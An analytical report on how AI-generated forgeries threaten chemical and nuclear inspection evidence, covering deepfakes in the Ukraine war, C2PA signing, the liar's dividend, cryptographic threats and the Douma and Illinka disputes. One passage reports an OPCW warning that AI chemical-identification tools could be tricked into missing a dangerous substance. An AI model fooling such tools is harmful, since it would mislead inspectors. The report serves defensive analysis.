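Several synthetic videos of officials ordering a surrender circulated in Ukraine between 2022 and 2024. In August 2026 Telegram channels that support the Kremlin spread AI-made videos of two Ukrainian lawmakers who appeared to call for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, counted about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). On 16 November a video appeared to show damage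 to the Kerch bridge, which links Russia to occupied Crimea, after a Ukrainian drone attack. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video From 'SUETA' Shows Damage To Kerch Strait Bridge* (2026) reported the same day that the video was made with Google's AI.

Governments share AI images too. In September 2026 a Russian embassy posted a picture of Vladimir Putin taking a selfie with other leaders at a summit. Summers reported in *Russian embassy's Putin selfie is an AI-generated fake* that the picture contained an invisible watermark left by AI software, and that two of the leaders in it had not attended. The picture wasn't treaty evidence, but it shows that material from an official source needs the same checks as a stranger's video.

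All of these were fairly easy to disprove. The lawmakers could deny what they appeared to say, and anyone with a recent satellite picture could look at the bridge. A faked grenade at a remote border post would be harder to expose.

### Has an inspectorate received one?

A search of published reports and news coverage up to early December 2026 found no case in which the OPCW, the IAEA or a UN fact-finding mission received AI-made evidence. The search was not exhaustive, and its result is weak evidence that no such case exists, because inspectorates have little reason to publish a list of the files they reject and can't report fakes they fail to notice. INTERPOL similarly warns police that agencies which have seen no synthetic media in their cases may have missed it.

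The nearest documented case comes from an ordinary court. Tan and colleagues report that a California court rejected an AI-generated video that was supposed to show a real witness and penalised those who submitted it.

Animesh Roul, who directs an Indian research group on conflict, raised the subject with the OPCW's member states in November 2024. In *State Disinformation, Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Weapons Non-Proliferation*, Roul (2025) wrote that AI could produce false official documents and testimony, and that people were already using such fakes to cast doubt on verified chemical attacks. But his examples were of automated accounts and content farms spreading misleading stories about Syria and Ukraine, and none involved forged evidence that reached an inspector.

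The inspectorates' published concerns are broader. In March 2026 the OPCW's expert group on AI warned that someone could trick AI tools that identify chemicals into missing a dangerous one. Laboratories usually check results with a second method and a reference sample, which guards against this. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, a summary of a January 2025 workshop, warned of disinformation on an unprecedented scale. It also said that AI can help review surveillance footage but can't replace inspectors or recommend conclusions. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, lists false information and manipulated satellite images among the risks to the open sources that the IAEA consults.

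| Evidence | Published AI-related weakness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical sample | Somebody could deceive AI tools that read laboratory data into missing a substance | OPCW |
| Sensor record | AI that reviews the footage can be wrong, so people have to check its results | IAEA |
| Document or satellite picture | AI can produce convincing official papers and alter pictures | Roul; *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* |
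| Phone video | Viewers miss many fakes and doubt some real footage, and detectors fail on new generators and shared copies | Liang and colleagues |
| Testimony | Software can swap a face or voice during a live call | INTERPOL |

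## Can a digital signature show that a picture is real?

A camera can attach proof of origin to a genuine picture as it is taken, as the IAEA's sealed cameras do, whereas detection software looks for signs of fakery in a suspect file. Content Credentials, an industry standard, lets ordinary cameras, phones and editing programs attach such proof too. The standard is written by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a collaboration of more than 300 organisations and individuals.

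### What the camera signs

Suppose the phone that photographed the grenade by the well near Illinka, at 18:32 on 12 October 2024, had supported Content Credentials. It would have built a signed record, which C2PA calls a manifest, in five steps.

1. The camera app writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions. C2PA (2025) counts 20 standard ones. They can cover the place, the time and the model of phone, and one compulsory assertion lists actions such as "created" or "edited".
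2. The app hashes the picture and stores the hash in a second compulsory assertion, which ties the record to that one file.
3. It collects hashes of all the assertions in a short list, called the claim, and signs the claim with a secret key.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority (an organisation that vouches for keys) confirms who or what holds the key.
5. If the phone is online, it asks a time-stamp authority, another outside service, to sign a hash of the record together with the current time.

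An inspector can then open the picture in a viewer program, which hashes it again, compares the result with the recorded hash, checks the signature and follows the certificate up to an authority on C2PA's trust list. Web browsers run similar checks before they show a padlock. The certificate also records a security level, which roughly indicates how well the device protects its key.

If someone crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new record and lists the old one as its parent. The inspector can follow these links back to the camera. A program that doesn't support the standard leaves a gap in the records, though C2PA notes that a later signer can still vouch for the file. That may be enough for a newspaper reader, but an inspectorate needs to know who filmed the scene, and a news agency's signature shows only that the agency vouched for the file when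 it signed.

An accused government may also reject the trust list because it is run by C2PA, a private coalition with an 11-member steering committee. C2PA has not commissioned an independent review of its specifications, but it cites two public reviews. One is by the US standards agency NIST, and the other is by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, and its partners. Russia is unlikely to be persuaded by the NSA's review. An inspectorate could reduce this problem by drawing up its own list of signers and issuing certificates for its own staff's cameras.

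### What a valid record proves

| Claim about the picture | Who vouches for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has changed the file since signing | Anyone can check it | Someone may have altered the picture before signing |
| A particular key signed it | The certificate authority | A thief or a faulty device may have used the key |
| The file existed by 18:40 | The time-stamp authority | The picture may be much older |
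| The phone took it at 18:32 by the well | Only the phone | Its clock or position may be wrong |
| A drone dropped the grenade there | Nobody | Someone may have placed it |

The time stamp in the third row sets the latest possible date for a picture but not the earliest, because anyone can have an old picture stamped today. A stamp is most useful when obtained soon after an event. If soldiers reported an attack at 18:12 and a time-stamp authority received the photograph at 18:40, a forger who first learned of the attack from that report had 28 minutes to work. That used to be a tight limit, but generative AI can make a picture in seconds. A forger who staged the attack could also have prepared the file the week before.

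C2PA acknowledges that a record does not establish whether the statements in it are true. A phone, like the IAEA's cameras, will sign a picture of a picture. Sony has tried to address this in its system for news organisations by recording depth information, which can show whether the lens was facing a flat surface. Depth data wouldn't reveal that somebody had planted a spent grenade beside a wall, because both are solid.

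### Few cameras sign, and copies lose the record

Leica sold the first camera with built-in Content Credentials in 2023. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, sign every photograph taken with their standard camera app. In May 2026 Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations, initially in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, that issues certificates and applies trusted time stamps. It worked with two camera models, each costing several thousand dollars. C2PA publishes a list of products that meet its requirements, but the list doesn't show how many people own them or how many owners were near an attack.

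Fixed security cameras would be especially useful to inspectors because they record even when no one expects an event. ONVIF, the body that sets standards for such cameras, has developed a way for each camera to sign groups of video frames with its own key. If someone removes or reorders frames, the signature check fails. In *‘Secure at the source’*, an interview given after ONVIF and C2PA became partners in June 2025, ONVIF's chairman, Leo Levit, said the method was not yet final and outreach to courts was at an early stage. He also said that any later "enhancement", such as removing noise, would invalidate the signature.

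Even when a camera signs a picture, the signed record may not reach the inspector. C2PA says that platforms may routinely remove or corrupt records because they resize and compress what people upload. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva note that a screenshot also breaks the link between a picture and its record. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real.

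C2PA partly solves this by letting the signer store a copy of the record online and put an invisible watermark in the picture that leads back to it. If there is no watermark, a service can search for the record using a fingerprint, a set of features computed from the picture. This search can return near matches as well as exact ones, so C2PA recommends that a person review the results.

Using a lookup service could tell its operator that somebody is examining a picture, whether the service needs the picture itself or only an identifier. If the picture came from a witness in hiding, the inspectorate should first find out who runs the service. Getting the original file from the phone avoids the lookup.

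### Nikon withdraws its certificates

On 27 August 2025 Nikon added a signing service to one camera, the Z6III, mainly for media organisations and creators. It confirmed a technical issue on 4 September and suspended the service the next day without describing the fault, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Later that month it told registered customers by email that it would stop issuing certificates. Nikon Rumors published the email in *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, under a headline saying that Nikon would also revoke every certificate already issued.

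Revoking a certificate means announcing that nobody should trust it any longer. Revocation was the right response, but it also discredited the signatures on genuine pictures from those nine days. A photographer who had signed real evidence on 1 September would have had to prove it was genuine by other means.

Revocation also works only if the checking program looks for it. Heise's *Photo news* reported that some other checking sites kept accepting falsified images after the fault became known. C2PA recommends that a record include proof of the certificate's status, but the device needs a connection to fetch that proof, so it may be missing. It can also be out of date. A status report from 1 September 2025 would correctly have shown a Nikon certificate in good standing, but would have been misleading a month later. Inspectors should therefore also check the certificate's current status, and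 ask the manufacturer when a fault began as well as when it was found.

### Apps built for evidence

The International Bar Association launched the app eyeWitness to Atrocities in 2015 for people documenting war crimes with ordinary Android phones. The user films inside the app, which records the time, the satellite position, and nearby phone masts and Wi-Fi networks. The app calculates a hash and stores the file encrypted, separately from the phone's normal gallery. The user, who can stay anonymous, then sends the file to a secure server. The organisation can later explain to a court how the app works and how it received the file.

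Investigators can also check the position by comparing the masts and networks with maps or by visiting the street. The app would also have helped with the soldier's picture from Mariivka, whose date the OPCW declined to confirm. The main drawback is that somebody has to install the app before an attack and remember to use it during one.

A court first relied on photographs taken with the eyeWitness app in 2018, when a military court in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, convicted two militia commanders of crimes against humanity over attacks on villages in 2012. Since the app did not exist in 2012, the photographs could show only what remained years later, such as graves and survivors' injuries. They helped to prove that the crimes had happened, but other evidence, including testimony, had to link the two men to them. One conviction in a national military court is encouraging,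 but it is weak evidence of how international judges would rule if a well-funded defence attacked the app itself.

In June 2022, Starling Lab, a research centre founded by Stanford University and the USC Shoah Foundation, and the company Hala Systems sent the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court a dossier on attacks on schools in Kharkiv, Ukraine. They had saved online posts about the attacks, hashed them and registered the hashes on several blockchains. The hashes can reveal changes made to the material after they collected it, but not before.

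The court's response to the dossier is harder to judge than the Bukavu verdict. The prosecutor's office accepts information from anyone, so its acceptance of the dossier doesn't show that the dossier is good evidence, and no judge is known to have ruled on it.

### What signing costs a witness

Proof of origin can lead a hostile government to the person who filmed. Nikon could email every customer registered for its service, so it had a list of them, and a government might demand or steal such a list. A certificate can help identify someone even if it doesn't contain their name. If a woman posts a signed holiday picture under her own name and sends investigators an anonymous clip from the same device, a shared certificate may link the clip to her.

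Google's Pixel 10 uses a new key and certificate for each picture so that outsiders can't link the pictures to each other. This also means a witness can't use the signatures to show that 40 pictures came from the same phone. Investigators can still examine the phone if she is willing to hand it over.

A witness may also want to remove one fact and keep the rest. Content Credentials allow this because the signature covers a list of the assertions' hashes, not the assertions themselves. If someone deletes the assertion containing the location but leaves its hash in the list, the signature will still pass, and the record will show that something is missing. But a short fact is easy to recover from its hash, because an attacker can hash the name of every village in the district and look for a match. The standard therefore lets a device mix in random data before hashing.

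Blurring a face changes the picture, so the mission has to sign the blurred version as a new file, with the original as its parent.

INTERPOL warns that doubt can make even authentic media unusable if its provenance is weak. Investigators may come to distrust footage from people without signing cameras because it is unsigned. How much suspicion a missing signature justifies depends on how many genuine videos from that place are signed.

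Suppose that 2% of genuine videos from a war zone are signed and no fakes are. If investigators consider a video 80% likely to be genuine and then find that it is unsigned, the likelihood ratio is 98% divided by 100%, which lowers their estimate only to 79.7%. If 90% of genuine videos from the war zone were signed, the ratio would be 10% divided by 100%, and the estimate would drop to about 29%.

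If a news agency uses signing cameras, it would be reasonable to ask why one of its pictures has no signature record. Investigators would learn almost nothing from asking this in Darfur, where hardly anyone can afford such a camera. Signing will probably spread in rich countries first, so an inspectorate shouldn't apply one rule everywhere. It should also allow for people who switched signing off because they were afraid.

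### How long a signature lasts

The OPCW's report on who was responsible for the 2016 chlorine attack on Kafr Zeita came out in 2026. A prosecution could take another decade, and digital signatures need maintenance to last that long.

A signed record without a trusted time stamp becomes invalid when its certificate expires, even if nobody has altered the file. Someone can add a stamp later, but only while the certificate is still valid. A refugee who carries a phone across a border and has no connection for a year could therefore lose the benefit of the signature. An inspector who receives a signed file should have it stamped the same day. According to C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, investigators can keep checking a properly stamped signature indefinitely.

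A signature can be trusted indefinitely only if the mathematics behind it holds. Anyone can see a public key and could, in principle, calculate the secret key from it, but the calculation would take too long. For P-256, a widely used signing method based on elliptic curves, the best published attack on an ordinary computer needs about 2^128 steps, far beyond any machine. A large quantum computer could do it much faster, so engineers have designed post-quantum methods, which should resist both kinds of computer.

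The question became more urgent in December 2026. On 2 December three US agencies said that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

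Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, and thought it would remain "the domain of national security". That is less reassuring for inspectorates than for bank customers, because the party with a motive to forge an inspectorate's evidence is usually a state.

Content Credentials could be affected by a weakness in 256-bit elliptic curves. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva name two signing methods in the specification that use such curves, P-256 and Ed25519. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read the NSA's new guidance as a sign that these curves are broken or much weaker than people had believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less convinced, since the NSA had already preferred other methods in earlier guidance. According to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that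 a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers mean something different by "broken" than most people do. The public evidence doesn't settle whether these curves are still secure.

The official timetables were already pushing organisations away from these methods.

| Body | Deadline |
|---|---|
| NIST | Deprecates RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 and disallows them after 2035 |
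| US federal systems | Post-quantum signatures by 2031 |
| NCSC | Highest-priority systems move by the end of 2030 |

NIST's dates come from its final report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), as summarised in EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, noted that the first date applies to every approved key size, so using a longer key of the same type does not avoid it. On 3 December NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the transition, starting with high-risk systems. Soghoian reported that the agency also plans a faster timetable. The NCSC kept its dates, but Whitehouse stressed that they were not optional.

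### Re-signing an archive

An archive can protect old signatures by stamping them again before anyone can forge them. Suppose a phone signs a photograph with P-256 in 2026, and a time-stamp authority stamps it the same day using another older method. In 2028 the archive hashes the photograph, the signature and the first stamp together, and obtains a new stamp that uses a post-quantum signature. If someone learns to forge P-256 signatures in 2035, they could sign a fake and date it 2026, but they couldn't produce a 2028 stamp for it. The real photograph has one, so its signature must have existed before forgery was possible.

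This takes little work even for large archives. The archive can hash its files in pairs, then hash the resulting hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. A single stamp on that last hash covers every file. For the 15,600 or so files in the Kafr Zeita case, this would take 14 rounds. To prove later that one video was in the archive, the OPCW would have to show only the video and 14 short hashes, and could keep the other files secret.

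Post-quantum signatures are bigger than current ones, but the difference hardly matters for camera footage. The strongest version of ML-DSA, one of NIST's new methods, has a signature of about 4,600 bytes, according to slides by NIST mathematician Regenscheid (2026), compared with 64 bytes for P-256. A security camera that signed once a second would add about 37 kilobits per second, roughly 1% of a typical video stream. Replacing the hardware will take longer, and the sealed cores of the IAEA's cameras, for example, may be slow to update.

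The new methods could have weaknesses too. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind ML-DSA. NIST assessed the work and remained confident in its standards. An archive can still protect itself against a flaw in one method by obtaining two stamps, one from ML-DSA and one from SLH-DSA, a slower NIST method whose security depends only on hash functions. Britain's NCSC advised organisations in *Cryptographic agility* (2026) to keep pace because cryptography is developing faster than they are used to.

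The weak point of re-stamping is that the archive has to know when forgery became possible. Nobody outside a small circle knows what the companies found or how long any government has known about it. An accused state such as Russia could claim that an intelligence service such as the NSA forged a signature in the autumn of 2026, before any archive had re-stamped its files. A post-quantum stamp from 2028 would not refute that claim, because it would show only that the signature existed by 2028.

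Inspectorates can guard against this with plain hashes, which need no secret key. The officials haven't named the affected algorithms, but NIST's list of methods to retire covers public-key cryptography, and SHA-256 isn't on it. On the day the OPCW receives a file, it could send the hash to all 193 member states, including the accused one. If the accused government later claimed that someone had altered the file after the OPCW received it, the government could check the file's hash against the one in its own records. A company called Surety set a commercial precedent in 1995, when it began printing a weekly hash of its customers' records in the *New York Times*. To hide a change to an old record, someone would have had to alter the printed hash in every library's copy of the newspaper.

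## Do findings hold when the accused state says the evidence is fake?

Even if the OPCW shared its hashes with every member state, an accused government could still claim in a single sentence that a file was fake when it arrived, and investigators may need months to answer it.

### The liar's dividend

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term *liar's dividend* in a paper on deepfakes first released in 2018. They argued that once people know how good fakes can be, a guilty person can more easily dismiss a genuine recording as fake, even if he has made no fakes himself.

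Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, published in 2024 as *The Liar's Dividend*. Participants read about or watched videos of real scandals involving politicians. Some then saw an invented reply in which the politician called the story misinformation. In one version the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in another the politician blamed political opponents.

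Both versions of the claim that the evidence was fake raised support for the politician across party lines, and by more than silence or an apology did. They worked mainly against written stories and had little effect against video. The video result offers inspectors limited reassurance, because the researchers ran the experiments before anyone could easily generate a convincing video. The participants were also ordinary citizens, whereas diplomats vote as their governments instruct them to.

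Doubt can help the accused even if few people believe the denial. In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. About 16% believed it and about a third weren't sure. Those who weren't sure trusted news on social media less. In two experiments, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that warning people about deepfakes didn't help them spot fakes but made them more likely to think real videos were fake. An inspectorate that issues general warnings about AI may therefore make its own evidence easier to dismiss.

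### The graves at Minab

On 28 February 2026 American strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities said around 170 people died, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some accounts belonging to Iranian opposition supporters abroad called it AI-generated, but Alimardani and Rigot report that later checks confirmed it was authentic.

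In this case, the people who called the photograph fake were opponents of Iran's government, not the accused. The government has long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, so they had some reason to distrust a picture from its foreign minister. That justified checking the photograph but not rejecting it. Graves are also fairly easy to check because they stay in place and other people can photograph them, whereas a cloud of tear gas disperses within minutes.

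People also misread innocent details as signs of AI. Alimardani and Rigot describe Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced within Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Users of the social network Bluesky accused him of being AI-generated because the words embroidered on his blanket were garbled, though misspelled English is common on mass-produced textiles. He spent hours arguing that he was real.

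The Minab picture shows only that somebody dug many small graves. Investigators would need other evidence, such as hospital records and missile fragments, to establish how many people died and whose weapon killed them.

### Ukraine's report and Russia's reply

The OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat, circulated Ukraine's report to all member states on 17 November 2026 at Ukraine's request, according to *ОЗХЗ на запит України оприлюднила розслідування про застосування військами Росії речовини CS* by Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency. Ukraine concluded that Russian soldiers had violated the Chemical Weapons Convention by using CS, a tear gas, near Illinka in September 2024. According to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026), the investigators found that a Mavic 3, a small commercial drone, had dropped a grenade on an observation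 post called Zemlya.

On 19 November Ukrainian prosecutors named Colonel Petr Popov, the commander of Russia's 345th Air Assault Regiment, as a suspect. They allege that he ordered a series of attacks in which his troops dropped at least seven CS grenades between September 2024 and January 2025. Channel 24's *Офицеру из России, отдававшему приказ о применении химического оружия* (2026) reports that the acting prosecutor general, Anton Kovalsky, credited the joint work of the security service, prosecutors and the OPCW.

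That credit could mislead readers, because the Secretariat did not blame Russia. It approved only how Ukrainian investigators had collected samples, examined digital evidence and maintained the chain of custody.

The Secretariat's role is limited by what member states have asked it to do. In November 2024 its head, Fernando Arias, stressed that nobody had "yet" asked it to establish the full facts about the grenade or to help identify perpetrators (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General on Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, 2024). A 2018 decision by member states lets the OPCW lend technical expertise to a state investigating an attack on its own territory. Ukraine's investigation fits that description, and the accusation remains Ukraine's own.

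Vladimir Tarabrin, Russia's envoy to the OPCW, called a Telegram post a fabrication. He was probably referring to a video of a tear-gas grenade falling on Ukrainian troops, which Meduza says investigators found on a pro-Russian channel. In his speech to the member states on 26 November, he also called Ukraine's total of more than 14,000 incidents "mythical", according to RIA Novosti's *Спонсоры Киева пытаются скрыть преступления, заявил постпред России в ОЗХО* (2026).

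His objection to Ukraine's total is stronger. OPCW laboratories have tested samples from five incidents, or about one in 2,800, and no outside body has checked the rest. Ukraine could make the total more credible without new laboratory work by letting outside doctors examine a random sample of medical records from the 3,000 incidents in which it says troops needed medical attention.

### What remains without the post

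Suppose that Tarabrin is right and the post is worthless. The table shows what would still support each step of Ukraine's accusation.

| Claim | Support apart from the post | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| A grenade containing CS lay in the trench | Two designated laboratories, seals and custody forms | Very well |
| A drone dropped it on 20 September | The guards' accounts and phone messages from that afternoon | Fairly well, but all of it comes from Ukraine |
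| The grenade was Russian-made | Its markings, and research into the manufacturer | Well, but soldiers capture each other's weapons |
| Russians flew the drone | The target, and signs that Russian units have such grenades and Ukrainian units don't use them | Moderately |
| Colonel Popov gave the order | Evidence that prosecutors have yet to present at a trial | Unclear |

Schemes, an investigative project of Radio Liberty, used Russian tax databases to show that the Institute of Applied Chemistry has long supplied the Russian Guard, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Journalists reveal which Russian units use chemical weapons against Ukraine* (2025). The institute makes RG-Vo grenades. Customs data and a photograph of boxes pointed to a shipment to a military chemical training ground in Saratov. Ukraine's security service supplied part of this evidence, so the research isn't fully independent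 of the accuser.

*Schemes identified Russian units that use chemical weapons against Ukrainian military personnel* reports that Russia's 114th Motorised Rifle Brigade claimed in May 2024 to have dropped such munitions. That is useful evidence that Russian troops used these grenades, but it concerns a different unit four months before Illinka. Ukraine (2025) told the OPCW that its own forces do not use RG-Vo grenades or any other tear gas against Russia, but it would presumably have said so even if they did.

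So the post matters most as evidence that Russians made the drop. If it is fake, the damage to Ukraine's case depends on who forged it. If a stranger invented it to attract followers, Ukraine made a mistake in using it, but the rest of its evidence is as good as before. If Ukrainian officials forged it, everything else that came from them deserves less trust.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a neutral government puts the odds that Russians dropped the grenade at 9 to 1 without the post, a probability of 90%. A genuine post that was ten times more likely if Russians did it would raise that to about 99%. If the post proved to be a stranger's forgery, the estimate would return to 90%. If it proved to be Ukraine's forgery, and Ukraine would be five times more likely to forge such a post if it had also staged the attack, the odds would fall to 1.8 to 1, or about 64%. Even a proven forgery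 wouldn't clear Russia, because accusers sometimes fake evidence against the guilty, as police have been known to do.

Tarabrin's claim can also be tested. Channels close for many reasons, so a closure is no sign of forgery, and other channels or commercial archives may have kept copies of the post. If the video was online before investigators reached the trench on 22 September 2024 and shows that trench, a forger would have had to prepare it in advance. If it first appeared after November 2024, a forger could have worked from the village, map and times that the OPCW had published by then. The video could also be genuine footage of a different attack. Ukraine could help by publishing the hash and date of its saved copy, and Russia by explaining why it thinks the post is forged.

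### Syria: one inquiry ends and another begins

The Syrian cases are older. In August 2015 the Security Council, including Russia, voted unanimously to create the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, which could name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. During 2016 the inquiry blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and the armed group Islamic State for one mustard attack. Russia disputed the findings against the Syrian government, but that November it voted to extend the inquiry for another year.

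In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed proposed sanctions on Syria that drew on the inquiry's findings. On 24 October 2017 Russia vetoed a further extension of the inquiry, arguing that the Council should first read its report on the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. The report came out two days later and blamed Syria. Russia vetoed two more proposals in November, the second for only 30 extra days, and the inquiry ended.

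Russia's complaint about the lack of a site visit was fair, but closing the inquiry did nothing to correct that.

No state has a veto at the OPCW. In June 2018 its members voted by 82 to 24 to let the Secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The Secretariat then set up the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which has published five reports.

| Published | Attack | Chemical | Who the IIT blamed |
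|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, three attacks in March 2017 | Sarin twice, chlorine once | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State |
| 2026 | Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |

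Assad's government refused to cooperate with the team and rejected its findings. In April 2021 the OPCW's members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights, which they had never done to a member before.

### The leaks about Douma

The hardest challenge to the OPCW came from inside it. In March 2019 its Fact-Finding Mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon in Douma. Two months later critics published a leaked assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineering expert who had worked in Douma. After studying the two gas cylinders found there and the damage to the buildings, he thought it more likely that the cylinders had been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would mean the attack was staged.

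Later that year WikiLeaks published an email from June 2018 in which a second inspector objected to a draft of the mission's interim report. The draft stated that the cylinders had probably released chlorine or a similar chemical. He argued that laboratories had found the relevant traces only in tiny amounts, and that the description would also cover household bleach. The OPCW left that conclusion out of the interim report it published in July 2018, apparently because of his objection, but the final report contained a similar one.

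In February 2020 the OPCW published the results of an inquiry into the leaks. Arias said the two men were "not whistle-blowers" but people who could not accept that the evidence didn't support their views. According to the OPCW, Henderson had never belonged to the mission, and the second inspector had left in August 2018, before most of the analysis. The mission had asked three outside experts in different countries about the cylinders, and all three found the damage consistent with a fall from the air.

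The inquiry dealt mostly with whether the men had broken confidentiality rules, which has no bearing on whether Henderson's engineering was right. The three outside opinions are relevant to that question, but the OPCW didn't name the experts and published only summaries of their work, so other engineers couldn't easily check the calculations. It would have been better to publish the calculations in full next to Henderson's.

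The IIT's 2023 report is the best evidence on whether findings hold up when the accused state disputes them. The team reviewed 70 samples and 66 witness statements, and commissioned new simulations of how the cylinders fell and how the gas spread. It concluded that at least one Syrian helicopter had dropped both cylinders and that the gas had killed 43 people. It also investigated the other explanations that Syria and its allies had suggested and found no concrete information to support them. The IIT was separate from the earlier team, had more evidence and reached a firmer conclusion, but it still belonged to the organisation whose findings were disputed.

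### The critics' strongest case

The critics' stronger argument is that the OPCW is an unreliable judge of its own work, which doesn't require proof that anyone staged the Douma attack. The OPCW responded to dissent with a confidentiality inquiry, and it keeps the names of its laboratories and many of its measurements secret. José Bustani, its first director-general, said the dissenting inspectors deserved a hearing. When Russia invited him to brief the Security Council in October 2020, the Council voted not to hear him.

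Russia's defenders can also argue that the OPCW treats its members unequally. It has visited Ukraine repeatedly, and Ukraine chose the samples. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Постпред РФ при ОЗХО предупредил о готовности Киева к химическим провокациям* (2026) reports that Russia asked the Secretariat in 2025 to send experts to Russia. Kazakov's *Постпред РФ при ОЗХО упрекнул Украину в нарушении конвенции о запрете химоружия* (2026) reports that Tarabrin, Russia's representative to the OPCW, was still complaining in October 2026 that the organisation was slow to send them. He also complained that Western governments label Russia's evidence "disinformation" without examining it, according to Sputnik's *俄联邦常驻禁止化学武器组织代表：西方无视俄罗斯有关基辅使用有毒化学品的消息* (2026). If he is right, those governments are dismissing evidence in the way they accuse Russia of doing.

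The charge of bias is weaker than the charge of secrecy. The OPCW blamed Islamic State, an enemy of Assad, for the attack on Marea. Its Fact-Finding Mission also investigated allegations made by Assad's own government, including two incidents in 2017 (OPCW, 2024). In 2026 inspectors found undeclared chemical munitions in Syria, so Assad's government had not told the truth about its stockpile. That makes its other denials less believable, though it doesn't show who dropped the cylinders on Douma.

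In September 2026, Tarabrin said the OPCW's report on Ukraine was full of "discrepancies" and questioned the experts' honesty, according to Balakirev (2026) in *В России усомнились в честности экспертов ОЗХО, бравших пробы на Украине*. He also faulted the Secretariat for still not naming a culprit, which it had no mandate to do. Russia had voted against giving it that power even in Syria.

The complaint about the visit to Russia deserves a practical answer. Russia reported in a 2025 paper to the OPCW, *Preparation for the use of toxic chemicals by special services of Ukraine*, that it had found improvised explosive devices with test tubes of an unknown liquid in Ilyinka, a village in the Donetsk region that is not the Illinka in the grenade case. Russia's Federal Security Service recorded the search, just as Ukraine's security service recorded the one in the trench. The OPCW could treat both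 cases alike by putting the tubes through the same custody and laboratory procedure and publishing the results. If Russia refused to hand over the samples, its complaint would be much weaker.

### What moved governments

In three well-known cases, governments took their main decisions before inspectors reported. The United States and Russia agreed on the removal of Syria's chemical weapons on 14 September 2013, two days before UN inspectors published their findings on Ghouta. In March 2018 more than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats over the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, before the OPCW confirmed the identity of the nerve agent in April. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syria a week after the Douma attack, before the Fact-Finding Mission reached the site.

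These governments relied on their own or their allies' intelligence, so the inspectors' evidence can't have moved them. Russia didn't need to accept that evidence in 2013 either. It kept suggesting that rebels had fired the sarin at Ghouta, but it helped to remove Syria's stockpile because the alternative was an American attack on its ally.

The response to Ukraine's report also followed existing alliances. *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dunya News, counted 34 countries and the European Union behind a joint statement calling for the "identification of perpetrators through the mechanisms of the OPCW". That is one fewer country than Vivdych reported. *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents* (Fenbert, 2026) lists Britain, Canada, Japan, Sweden and Ukraine itself among the signatories. In November 2024, when there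 was less evidence, 59 states had joined a similar statement. The two texts differed and non-proliferation directors issued the later one, so the drop doesn't prove that support has fallen. But nothing in the two counts suggests that two more years of evidence won over new governments.

Formal votes suggest that evidence has a small effect on states' positions. The 2021 decision to suspend Syria came after the IIT's first report and cited its findings. Five more states voted in favour, and nine fewer against, than in the 2018 vote that led to the IIT. The two votes were on different questions, so this is weak evidence of a shift. The 34 abstentions in 2021 may matter more, but they are hard to interpret, because some of those governments may have doubted the findings while others may have accepted them but not wanted a quarrel with Russia.

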